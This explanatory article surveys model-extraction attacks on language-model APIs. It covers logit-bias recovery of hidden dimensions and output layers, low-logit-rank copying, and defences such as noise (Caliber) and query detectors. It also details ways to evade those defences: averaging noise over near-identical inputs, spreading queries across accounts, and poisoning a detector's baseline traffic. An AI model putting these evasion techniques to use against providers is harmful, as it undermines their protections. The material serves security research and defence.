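For the toy model's first prompt, owl has the highest logit, 5, and dog the lowest, 1. An API that shows only the top two tokens would normally return owl and fox. If the attacker adds 6 to dog's logit, it becomes 7, and the API returns log probabilities of −0.185 for dog and −2.185 for owl. The formula gives −2.185 + 0.185 + 6 = 4, which is the true gap between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues print the last term as −B, which would give −8. This must be a misprint, since the equation just before it leads to +B. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024),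 who discovered the same weakness independently, give the correct sign in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

Each query returns five log-probabilities, one of them for R, so the attacker learns four logits per query. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. The logits for each prompt are still off by an unknown constant, which he removes by subtracting the average of each column of Q from that column's entries. If he wants only the hidden dimension, he can ignore most of the vocabulary, because the logits of slightly more than h tokens are enough to show the drop.

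Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get several prompts' worth of answers from one query. They put a large bias on a token x and a smaller bias on four others. The model then wrote x over and over, and at each step the API returned the log-probabilities of the other four tokens. Each step counts as a new prompt because the text is one x longer.

OpenAI's API gave Finlayson and colleagues different numbers for the same query on different occasions. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on slightly different hardware. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased. The gap between those two varies from copy to copy but does not change with the bias, so they could use it to identify which copy had answered.

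The attack also works on much more restrictive APIs, such as one that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. In the toy model's first prompt, lowering fox by 1 raises owl's probability from 65.7% to 77.6%, which can only happen if fox started at 24.2%. If the API returns no log-probabilities, an attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model starts to choose it. The bias needed gives the gap between that token's logit and the most likely token's. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the main method.

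### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues ran the main method on five models that OpenAI offered on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

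OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo, which was still in wide use. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights matched the real ones with a typical error of at most 0.0007, again after alignment by the best G. The paper states in one sentence that the attack on the whole layer worked on all five models, but its table of results shows that the attack was not carried out on the other three, to keep their weights secure. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

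Recovering this layer doesn't give an attacker a working model. In LLaMA 65B, the layer has 32,000 rows of 8,192 weights, about 0.4% of the model's weights, and it is useless without the layers that produce the hidden state. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The hidden dimension is of some interest to competitors because it usually increases with a model's total size.

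Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities in February 2024 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They treated this as an upper limit, because each corrupted answer adds a spurious dimension, and guessed that the true figure was 4,096, since designers traditionally choose powers of two. Most known models with that hidden dimension have about seven billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. The guess about powers of two is weak, because OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has one of 1,600.

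### Identifying a model from the shape of its outputs

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in checking on providers than in stealing from them. They call the space that holds all of a model's answers its "image". In the toy model, this is the plane in which fox equals cat plus dog and owl equals twice cat minus dog. Anyone who knows the plane can work out fox and owl from cat and dog alone. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that knowing the image would cut the queries needed for one full answer from 20,000 to about 800, once someone had paid to find the image.

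Two different models almost never share an image, so a single full answer can identify the model that produced it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia 70M saved at different points in its training. An answer from one version fitted that version's image but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. A customer could use this to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the logits change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. A new image suggests the provider has retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, though the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

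However, someone who has extracted a model's image through the API can make up numbers that fit it and claim that they came from the model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposed a stricter test, which relies on the fact that the model rescales its hidden state to a fixed length. Hidden states of equal length lie on the surface of a sphere, and multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so all of a model's logits lie on that ellipsoid.

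Suppose the toy model rescaled its hidden states to length 5. It could then produce the hidden state (3, 4), because 3² + 4² = 25, and the logits would be 3, 4, 7 and 2. A forger who knew only the plane might submit the logits 5, 5, 10 and 5. These satisfy both rules about fox and owl, but they correspond to the hidden state (5, 5), which is longer than 5, so a verifier who knows W would reject them.

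Researchers compared four open models, Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. They adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' images, as a forger would, and measured how far the results lay from each model's ellipsoid. Each output was always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that had produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test could also distinguish Olmo 2 from the version saved just before training ended.

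Every known method of forging this signature starts with finding the ellipsoid. Five points determine the ellipse in the toy model's plane, and a model with hidden dimension h requires about h²/2 points. The time needed to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the time by 64. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries alone would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo (assuming a hidden dimension of 4,650) and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like gpt-4-turbo. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the fitting for the 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, but they advise treating that figure with caution because they extrapolated it from ellipsoids of up to 256 dimensions. No one has proved that a faster method is impossible.

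They suggest that providers could give the secret ellipsoid to a trusted third party, which could then settle disputes about whether a model produced a harmful output. But a dishonest user could still splice together genuine outputs from different conversations, and the scheme needs log-probabilities, which fewer and fewer APIs return.

### What the companies changed

Carlini and colleagues had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic didn't need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

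Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack completely, but it would have hurt customers who use it to control a model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggested that a list of forbidden tokens could replace it and preserve some of these uses. A company could instead change the model by splitting the final layer in two with a nonlinear step between them, but this is inefficient because the new layer would be very large. Adding fake dimensions filled with random numbers is more efficient. This made GPT-2 Small look as if its hidden dimension were 1,024, which conceals the model's width and barely affects its predictions. Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of biased queries per prompt, but an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. Adding noise and detecting suspicious queries are more general defences against extraction.

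OpenAI and Google restricted the combined use of logit bias and log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that the attack is ten times cheaper with both, so the restriction makes it more expensive but still possible. Finlayson and colleagues doubted that the expense would be enough protection, since someone might pay for a model's image once and publish it, making queries cheap for everyone else.

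OpenAI kept both logit bias and log-probabilities, but a developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* worked out that the bias now affected only which token the model chose, and not the log-probabilities the API reported. He had been setting the bias to 100 for a few tokens so that the top log-probabilities would cover only those tokens, which is a convenient way to compare a fixed set of answers. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a developer who wanted to remove certain tokens and sample from the rest found that this no longer worked either. OpenAI had by then begun returning the top 20 log-probabilities instead of five, which partly makes up for the loss when the answers of interest are fairly likely.

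The change probably didn't stop a slower version of the attack. An attacker can still use a large bias to make the model write any token, and if the API reports that token's unbiased log-probability, he learns one value per query instead of four. In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues assumed that users could still find any token's log-probability in roughly this way, though only for a few of OpenAI's models. They also called OpenAI the only major provider still offering log-probabilities, but J_Kvt, the developer who asked Google about the newest Gemini models, could still get them from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

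Google's 3.X models no longer provide log-probabilities, which were the main way to recover the final layer of Google's models. OpenAI's help pages still describe logit bias, with the same range from −100 to 100, but its API reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that parameter support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

Where an API does return log-probabilities, they still reveal smaller facts. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call to infer the number format in which a model computes its logits. They searched for a constant that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, turned them into numbers that a given format can store. If a format could store only whole numbers, for example, log-probabilities of −0.3, −2.3 and −5.3 would fit it, because adding 0.3 makes all three whole. The team found that GPT-3.5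 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's top 20 logits could also predict, better than chance, details of the input that the question was not about.

### The layers behind the last one

No one appears to have recovered a deeper layer of a production model since 2024, but the last-layer attack gives an attacker a starting point. Once he has his version of W, he can convert the logits for any prompt into a hidden state, though in his own coordinates, as (1, 0) where the toy model had (3, 1). He then has the output of the model's second-to-last stage, but he doesn't know that stage's input.

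In the attacks on small networks, the attacker knew the input to each layer because he had already recovered the layers before it. To get past the final layer of a language model, he would have to work backwards through a nonlinear step, where counting dimensions fails. The outputs of a linear layer with 1,024 inputs fill at most 1,024 dimensions, but a nonlinear step can bend that space so that it spreads into many more. The blog post says that a single nonlinearity is enough to break the attack and that extending it directly to the whole model is probably impossible.

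Theorists have made some progress on simplified models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how an attacker who can see only the outputs could recover the weights of attention layers. Its impact statement describes the setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies when an attacker can provably learn a whole model's behaviour, rather than its weights.

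## Learning a whole language model from its token probabilities

An attacker can make a working copy of a language model without its weights if he learns its behaviour well enough. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports a regularity in the token probabilities of several open models, which could in principle make this possible. It also proves that a program can use the regularity to copy a model by querying it, although real models do not meet the conditions of the proof.

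### Logit rank

The regularity appears in a very large table. Each row is the beginning of a text, and each column is a continuation plus one possible next token. Each entry is the logit the model gives that token after reading the beginning and the continuation. Golowich and colleagues centre the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary, as in the attack on the final layer.

Here is a corner of such a table, with made-up values.

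| Beginning | "the" → snow | "the" → moon | "we lit the" → fire | "we lit the" → lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was cold and | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| It was late and | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| It was cold and late and | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so two patterns are enough to build all three. The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns needed to build every row by scaling and adding them. A model has logit rank d if every table of this kind has rank at most d, whatever beginnings and continuations it covers.

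A model with a narrow final layer can still have a high logit rank. The layer limits the logits at any one position to combinations of a few patterns, but the combination that relates one row to the others could change as the text goes on. The third row might be the sum of the other two after "the" and their difference after "we lit the". In a model with low logit rank, the same combination works for every continuation. Golowich and colleagues point out that even with a hidden dimension of 1, the rank of the full table could grow exponentially with the length of the text.

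They also prove that a model has logit rank d exactly when a simple machine whose state is d numbers can reproduce it. The machine multiplies its state by one matrix to get the logits and draws a token. It then multiplies the state by a second matrix, which depends on the token and its position, and repeats. It has no attention layers or ReLUs, so it is much easier to analyse than the model it reproduces.

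### Measurements on open models

Golowich and colleagues measured OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, the only one of the five not based on attention. They took up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the full table would have had ten trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

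They then computed the table's singular values and found that the i-th largest was roughly proportional to i^(−α), where α depends on the model. If α is above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns gives the same accuracy however large the table becomes. If α is below 0.5, the number of patterns needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. OLMo-7b had an α of about 0.536, and most of the other trained models had values slightly above 0.5. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374, so the regularity comes from training and not just from the network's design.

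These values are close to the threshold. Golowich and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for tables too large to compute because they found much the same α in smaller parts of each table. But they also note that the fitted α tends to fall slightly as the table grows, which weakens their argument when α is only 0.036 above the threshold.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) published a second measurement six weeks later in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. They used 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens from OLMo2-1b and approximated the table with 5 to 500 patterns. The average error was roughly proportional to d^(−0.1), where d is the number of patterns. At that rate, going from 5 patterns to 500 removes only about 37% of the error, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as many patterns. "Approximately low rank" therefore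 describes these models only loosely.

Even so, the regularity is strong enough to generate text. In the toy example, someone could continue "It was cold and late and" without sending it to the model. They would get the logits after each of the other two beginnings, add them, draw a token, append it to both beginnings and repeat. Golowich and colleagues did this with OLMo-1b for 50 prompts, using weighted combinations of 40,000 other beginnings. Over 15 tokens, the resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint, or of the same model limited to the last five tokens.

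The method also worked, though less well, when the other beginnings were random sequences of tokens. In one of these runs, a sentence about an Oklahoma radio station continued with "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". Golowich and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use this to bypass a filter that blocks certain prompts. However, they had to query the model on the target prompt itself to find the weights. They expect that another model could supply the weights instead, but did not test this.

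### Why the learner has to choose its queries

A model with low logit rank can still be hard to copy from samples of its text. Suppose a model writes four random bits and then a fifth. The fifth bit is 1 if certain secret positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, except that the model writes the wrong value 10% of the time. This is an example of noisy parity. If the secret positions are the first and third, 1001 has a single one at those positions, so the next bit is usually 1.

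This model's logit rank is at most 2. A beginning affects the rest of the text only through whether its secret positions contain an odd or even number of ones, so beginnings of the same length produce at most two different rows.

An observer could test all 16 possible sets of secret positions for four bits against samples of the model's text, but several hundred bits give far too many sets to test. If the model made no errors, he could solve linear equations instead, but the errors accumulate as he combines the equations. No one knows an efficient way to find the secret positions from samples, and some cryptography relies on the problem being hard. If that assumption is right, no efficient program can learn every model of low logit rank from samples.

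The problem is easy for someone who can choose the beginnings. He queries the model after 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 and finds that the next bit is 1 with probability 90%, 10%, 90% and 10%, so the secret positions must be the first and third. A version with 500 bits takes 500 queries. He does not need to see the probabilities, since about twenty samples after each beginning would almost certainly reveal the answer.

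### What the theorem guarantees

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra had already found an efficient algorithm for learning a different class of models. Their table contains the probabilities of whole continuations instead of logits. The class includes hidden Markov models, which move at random between a limited number of hidden states and produce tokens according to the current state.

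Real language models do not fit this description. Different prompts lead to almost entirely different continuations, so no row of the probability table is close to a combination of the others. For example, a model that writes 20 random bits and then repeats them has a probability table with a rank of about one million, but a model with a logit rank of at most 21 can match its behaviour arbitrarily closely.

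The later theorem, from December 2025, covers models that are close to having low logit rank. It guarantees that a program can build a nearly perfect copy of such a model if it can get the next-token probabilities after any text it chooses. The number of queries grows as fixed powers of the text length, the vocabulary and the rank, and not exponentially. More precisely, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, Golowich and colleagues prove the following:

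- The target writes texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. Some table of rank d matches its logits with an average error of ε, for text pieces drawn from the model.
- For each query, the learner submits any beginning and receives the exact log-probability of every possible next token.
- With high probability, the learner produces a copy whose total variation distance from the target is at most η. This means that for any set of texts, the probabilities that the copy and the target will write one of them differ by at most η.
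- The learner needs about T¹³ d⁴ V⁴ / η⁴ queries, and its running time is polynomial in that number.
- The error ε must be no more than about η⁹ / (T³¹ d^9.5 V⁴).

For texts of 20 tokens, a rank of 500, a vocabulary of 100,000 and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁵¹ queries. A closely related theorem in the same paper has V in place of V⁴, which would reduce the figure to about 5 × 10³⁶. These are upper limits, so a practical program might need far fewer queries, but the theorem does not provide an attack that anyone could carry out.

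The limit on ε is a more basic problem. Even without the factors for text length and vocabulary, the error must be below d^(−9.5), but the measured error falls only as d^(−0.1). For d = 500, these are about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ and 0.5, and using more patterns widens the gap, so OLMo2-1b is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the difference and ask whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on d. They still regard their result as the first complete learning guarantee for a plausible description of modern language models. The description has the right general form, but the theorem does not yet apply to the models they measured.

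They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a children's story model with about eight million parameters. The rank-4,000 copy produced text about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". They present a few such sentences as readable output, not as evidence that the copy matches the original's probabilities.

Even a perfect copy would reproduce only the target's behaviour. It would consist of stored logits and a procedure for combining them, and would contain none of the target's weights.

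### How the learner builds its copy

The algorithm is simplest when the rank is exactly d, the case that Golowich and colleagues solved first. For each length of text, the learner keeps a short list of beginnings and a short list of continuations. It draws texts from the model and looks for a beginning whose row it cannot build from the rows of the beginnings already listed. When it finds one, it adds that beginning to the first list and a continuation that shows the difference to the second. Each added pair raises the rank of the listed table by one, so the learner adds at most d pairs for each length.

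The learner then extends each listed beginning by each possible token and computes how to build the extended beginning's row from the rows of listed beginnings of the same length. It can now write text by keeping a weight for each listed beginning, combining their stored logits using these weights, drawing a token and updating the weights.

For models that are only approximately low rank, the learner needs a better way to choose continuations. A row has far too many entries to query, and a random sample misses rare continuations, which can become important when the learner scales and adds logits. In Golowich and colleagues' method, the learner tests its draft copy on new text from the model. When the copy fails on a continuation, the learner adds that continuation to the list and starts again. Each added continuation covers a new direction, so in a space of d dimensions the copy can fail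 only about d times for each position in the text, up to logarithmic factors.

Errors can also build up as the copy writes. If it updated its weights one token at a time, they could grow at every step by a factor as large as the number of listed beginnings. To prevent this, the copy recalculates the weights for the whole text before each new token, keeping each weight no greater than 2. Calculating them is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

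Finally, the learner has to avoid querying text the model would almost never write, because a model that is close to low rank on ordinary text may not be close to low rank on such text. Each query therefore joins pieces of two texts the model generated, with an arbitrary token between them. Golowich and colleagues could not rule out that Liu and Moitra's algorithm would query very unlikely text.

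### Copying from text alone

The theorem requires the log-probability of every token, which none of the commercial APIs described earlier returns. A user who receives only text could estimate the probabilities by repeatedly sampling the next token after the same text. Golowich and colleagues show that this works if the centred logits always lie between −λ and λ, but the number of samples grows in proportion to V·e^(2λ), where V is the vocabulary size. With λ = 10 and V = 100,000, estimating the logits at one position would take nearly 50 trillion samples.

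Learning the model takes far less work if the API lets users raise the temperature. Dividing the logits by a large enough temperature brings them all between −1 and 1, which reduces e^(2λ) from about 485 million to 7.4. This would not work on Anthropic's recent models, because users can't change their temperature.

As of December 2025, it was not known whether an algorithm could efficiently learn a model from samples alone when the logits are large. Golowich and colleagues show that a sufficiently strong positive result would also solve what appears to be an open problem about learning certain yes-or-no functions, so such a result may be hard to find. Liu and Moitra's algorithm works from samples, but only for models with a low-rank probability table, which real language models do not have.

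Reasoning models present a further obstacle, because their answers depend on a reasoning trace that users of commercial models can neither choose nor read. The theorem applies to a learner who can choose every opening token and see the probabilities of whatever comes next.

### What no disguise can hide

Learning from queries also limits what an owner can protect by scrambling a program before giving it to customers. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues published a formal definition of this scrambling, called program obfuscation. An obfuscator turns one program into another that computes the same function and is not much larger or slower. Anything someone can efficiently learn by studying the new program must also be efficiently learnable by choosing inputs to the original and seeing only the outputs. For example, an obfuscated password checker would let its holder test guesses, but reading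 the code would not help them find the password.

The definition lets the holder run the program on any input. If an efficient algorithm can learn the program's function from queries, the holder can use that algorithm to produce a readable program that computes the same function. No disguise can prevent this as long as the program still gives the right answers. An API has the same limitation, although its users never receive even a disguised copy of the program.

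Someone who can choose the beginnings can therefore find the secret positions in the noisy parity example. Golowich and colleagues show that their algorithm can also learn functions that are close to a weighted sum of a few parities. This is a weaker version of a result that Kushilevitz and Mansour proved in 1991. If a language model's logit rank were exactly low, someone with access to its logits could learn the model too.

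Pseudorandom functions escape this limit. Such a function combines an input with a secret key, and no efficient observer who lacks the key can distinguish its outputs from random ones, even if he chooses the inputs. His earlier queries do not help him predict the output for a new input, so he cannot learn the function, and obfuscating a program that computes it could still hide something from him. But Barak and his colleagues showed that no obfuscator works for every program. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are even some pseudorandom functions for which every program reveals something that queries would not.

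A useful language model cannot look random to everyone, because its answers follow patterns that carry over from one prompt to another. But an outsider may still be unable to efficiently learn everything it does. Its owner could in principle build in a pseudorandom function, so that no one without the key could predict the model's responses to certain inputs. Such a model could not have an exactly low logit rank, because if it did, the learning algorithm could predict those responses.

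## Rounding scores, adding noise and watching for suspicious queries

Each accurate answer to a query reveals some information about the model. To limit this, the owner can make answers less exact or stop serving people who seem to be copying the model. These two defences are meant to work against extraction in general, whereas the restrictions that OpenAI and Google introduced in 2024 were aimed at one attack.

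### Rounding and returning fewer scores

The simplest change is to round each score. In Dong's restaurant review example, probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4% would become 98%, 1% and 0%. A customer would still learn that the review is neutral, but neither they nor someone copying the model would learn that the second label was only twice as likely as the third. Small scores are useful for distillation because they show which answers the target scores as similar. For example, a photo of a cat might get a little probability for "dog" and almost none for "truck".

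Rounding also slows attacks on weights. In the 2016 attack on logistic regression, each exact probability gave the attacker one exact equation for the weights. If the API rounds to two decimals, a reply of 0.97 could mean anything from 0.965 to 0.975, so the weighted sum behind it could be anywhere from 3.32 to 3.66. But if the attacker can change the input gradually, he can search for the point where the reply switches from 0.97 to 0.96. The true probability there is 0.965, which again gives him an exact equation. Halving the search range twenty times narrows it to a millionth of its starting size, so attacking a model with ten inputs takes about 220 queries instead of 11.

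The owner can go further and return only the top few scores, or only the winning label. Even this may make little difference to a copier who has enough inputs. In *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a student model trained on only an image classifier's labels reached 60.5% accuracy, while students trained on all 100 scores for each image reached between 59.7% and 61.0%. Each student trained on 25,000 images, and the scores would probably have mattered more with fewer images.

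### How repetition removes noise

Instead of rounding, an owner can add a random number to each score. Suppose a token's true logit is 2, and the API adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every reply. An attacker who repeats the query might receive 2.08, 1.91, 2.13 and 1.96. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the errors partly cancel when he averages the replies. The typical error of an average of M replies is

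0.1 / √M,

which is 0.01 after 100 repeats and 0.001 after 10,000.

Adding new noise to each reply can undo the benefit of rounding. If a true probability of 0.973 always rounds to 0.97, an attacker learns nothing more by repeating the query. If the API adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 before it rounds, some replies will be 0.96, 0.98 or 0.99, and the average of many replies will be close to 0.973. About 400 repeats reduce the typical error to 0.0005.

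The usual fix is to make the noise depend on the input. The server can compute the noise from the input and a secret key, using a pseudorandom function of the kind described in the last section. The same query then always gets the same noise, so the error stays at 0.1 however many replies the attacker averages.

He can get around this by sending nearly identical inputs. Slightly changing one pixel of a photograph barely affects the true scores, but the server treats the result as a new input and computes new noise. Averaging the scores from a hundred such variants brings the error back down to about 0.01, as long as their true scores are nearly equal. For text, he can add a space or rephrase the question, though rephrasing may change the true scores more than altering a pixel does, which makes the average less accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could cancel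 their noise this way, but they did not measure how well it works.

### Caliber

Caliber is a method for choosing how much noise to add to the scores sent to accounts that a detector has flagged. Other accounts receive unmodified scores. The provider picks the accuracy a flagged account should get, such as 85% of the model's normal accuracy, and Caliber calculates the noise that produces it. The server adds the noise to the logits, then computes the probabilities as usual.

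The same amount of noise affects different models differently. Suppose the top two logits are 1 apart in one model and 4 apart in another. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reverses their order about 24% of the time in the first model and about 0.2% of the time in the second. Caliber therefore measures the gap between the top two logits on a set of test inputs and takes the median, S. It expresses noise with standard deviation σ as

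v = σ² / S².

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy then falls along a similar curve for every model they tested. If A is the share of the model's advantage over random guessing that remains, the curve is

A = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v / v₅₀)^p).

v₅₀ is roughly the noise level at which half the advantage is gone, p sets how steeply accuracy falls, and c is a small remainder. The provider fits these three numbers to a model once and then solves for the noise it needs. On eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy missed the target by 1.4% on average and 3.4% at worst. On 25 combinations of image models and datasets, the average miss was 1.1%. A provider can skip the fitting and reuse a curve from other models, but the average miss on the language models then rises to about 8%.

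The language models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the API returned one logit for each answer letter, so the models worked as classifiers. Wang and colleagues leave written answers to future work.

Two attacks tested whether the noise spoils a copy. The first targeted an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The attacker sent it 25,000 new photographs and used the scores to train students of three designs from scratch. The second targeted Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker sent it 12,042 exam questions and trained three smaller Qwen models, which could already answer many of the questions correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

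| Model | Before copying | No defence | Target kept at 95% | Target kept at 85% | Target kept at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image target | – | 64.0 | 60.7 | 54.3 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-56 student | – | 59.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| ResNet-110 student | – | 61.0 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| VGG-16 student | – | 60.1 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 51.5 |
| Language target | – | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| 0.5B student | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
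| 1.5B student | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| 3B student | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

The mildest setting had little effect. At the strongest setting, the two larger student language models ended up slightly worse than before training, so the attacker's queries did not improve them. The smallest still gained 2.3 points. Each student language model was tested on only 2,000 questions, and Wang and colleagues advise against reading much into the differences between one setting and the next.

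At the strongest setting, the image students were more accurate than the noisy scores they learned from. Each student trained on thousands of photographs, and the errors on different photographs partly cancelled, as they do when an attacker repeats a query. This removed about 40% of the damage without repeating any queries.

An attacker could remove nearly all of the noise's effect by paying for repeated queries. In a separate run with the target's accuracy kept at 75% and fresh noise added to each reply, the student's accuracy was 50.0% with one query per image, 56.9% with four and 60.4% with 16, against 60.5% with no defence. When the noise was fixed for each input, the student reached only 50.3% with 16 queries per image. Wang and colleagues prove that, with fresh noise, no method of combining replies has a lower worst-case error than averaging. The proof covers recovering the true scores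 for a single input and does not set a minimum number of queries for copying the whole model.

If the detector wrongly flagged an honest customer at the strongest setting, that customer would see accuracy on the image task fall by 16.8 points, while the attacker's copies lost only 8.6 to 10.8. On the exam questions, the customer would lose 18.9 points and the copies lost 3.5 to 4.9, though the copies had less to lose because they began with some knowledge of their own. The noise at this setting changed 39% of the target's exam answers overall, and 60% on the fifth of questions where the target had been least certain. Wang and colleagues argue that providers can flag more accounts if the penalty is noise instead of a ban. That seems reasonable for the mild settings, but those barely hinder copying.

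An API that returns only labels could use the same noise to make some of the labels wrong. This lowered the image student to 44.9%, but repeating each query 64 times and taking the majority label raised it back to 56.0%. Customers also get a wrong or altered answer whenever a label changes, because the API returns no lower-ranked scores that could be changed instead.

Earlier defences changed the scores in ways meant to disrupt a student model's training more than random noise would. Prediction poisoning, for example, altered the scores so that a student training on them would adjust its weights in an unhelpful direction. Later attackers estimated the original scores before training, which made the defence less effective than it had first appeared.

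### Why a thousand queries reveal more than one

Caliber relies on a detector to decide which accounts to flag, and a single query rarely provides enough evidence. A student revising for an exam and a company copying a model might both ask which nerve controls the diaphragm, but the company will go on to ask thousands of medical questions spread evenly over the subject, which few students do.

An invented example shows how weak evidence adds up. Suppose a detector gives each query a suspicion score. For honest users the scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and for the attacker they average 0.1. One query tells the detector almost nothing. Over n queries, the attacker's total rises to 0.1 × n, while the random variation in the total rises only to √n. Measured in standard deviations, his signal is therefore

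0.1 × n / √n = 0.1 × √n.

After 10,000 queries from one account, the signal is 10, which almost never happens by chance. If the attacker splits the queries evenly over 100 accounts, each sends 100 queries and has a signal of 1. A detector that flags accounts above 3 would catch about two of those 100 accounts and would wrongly flag one in 740 honest accounts.

The provider can still recover the evidence if it knows which accounts to combine, since the hundred accounts together again give a ratio of signal to random variation of 10. Combining everyone's traffic hides the signal. With 10,000 attack queries among a million, the total signal and the random variation are both 1,000, so the ratio is 1.

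### A simple detector, and its first results

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look at batches of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or from many. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the batch with past traffic using a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

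(average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

Suppose two queries have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same topic and 0 if they are not, and past traffic is half cooking and half sport. A new batch with the same mixture scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. A batch made up entirely of an attacker's medical questions scores 1 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5. If only 10% of the batch is medical and the rest is split evenly between cooking and sport, the score is 0.415 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.015. The score is proportional to the square of the attacker's share of the batch, so reducing that share to a tenth reduces the score to a hundredth.

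Liu and colleagues set the alarm level by comparing 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches and taking the score that 95% of them stayed below, a method that needs no examples of attacks. They tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary queries. The attacks used medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The ordinary queries came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, in one pairing, and from standard research datasets such as film reviews or news articles in the other 13.

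| Attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The first row is the false-positive rate per batch. A service that receives 150 million queries a day would fill 100,000 batches, so a 0.3% rate would cause 300 false alarms a day.

At a 5% share, the detection rate varied widely between pairings. The detector caught every batch in two pairings but only 4% of batches in two others, where the attack text resembled the ordinary queries. It also worked better on larger batches. In a test on five pairings at the same share, it caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100.

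Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who picks queries that resemble ordinary traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of a batch, this approach lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy, a film-review classifier, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Slipping attack queries into the past traffic that the detector treats as normal was more damaging. When attack queries made up 5% of that past traffic, the detector flagged 62.7% of ordinary batches and almost none of the batches in which 5% of queries were attacks.

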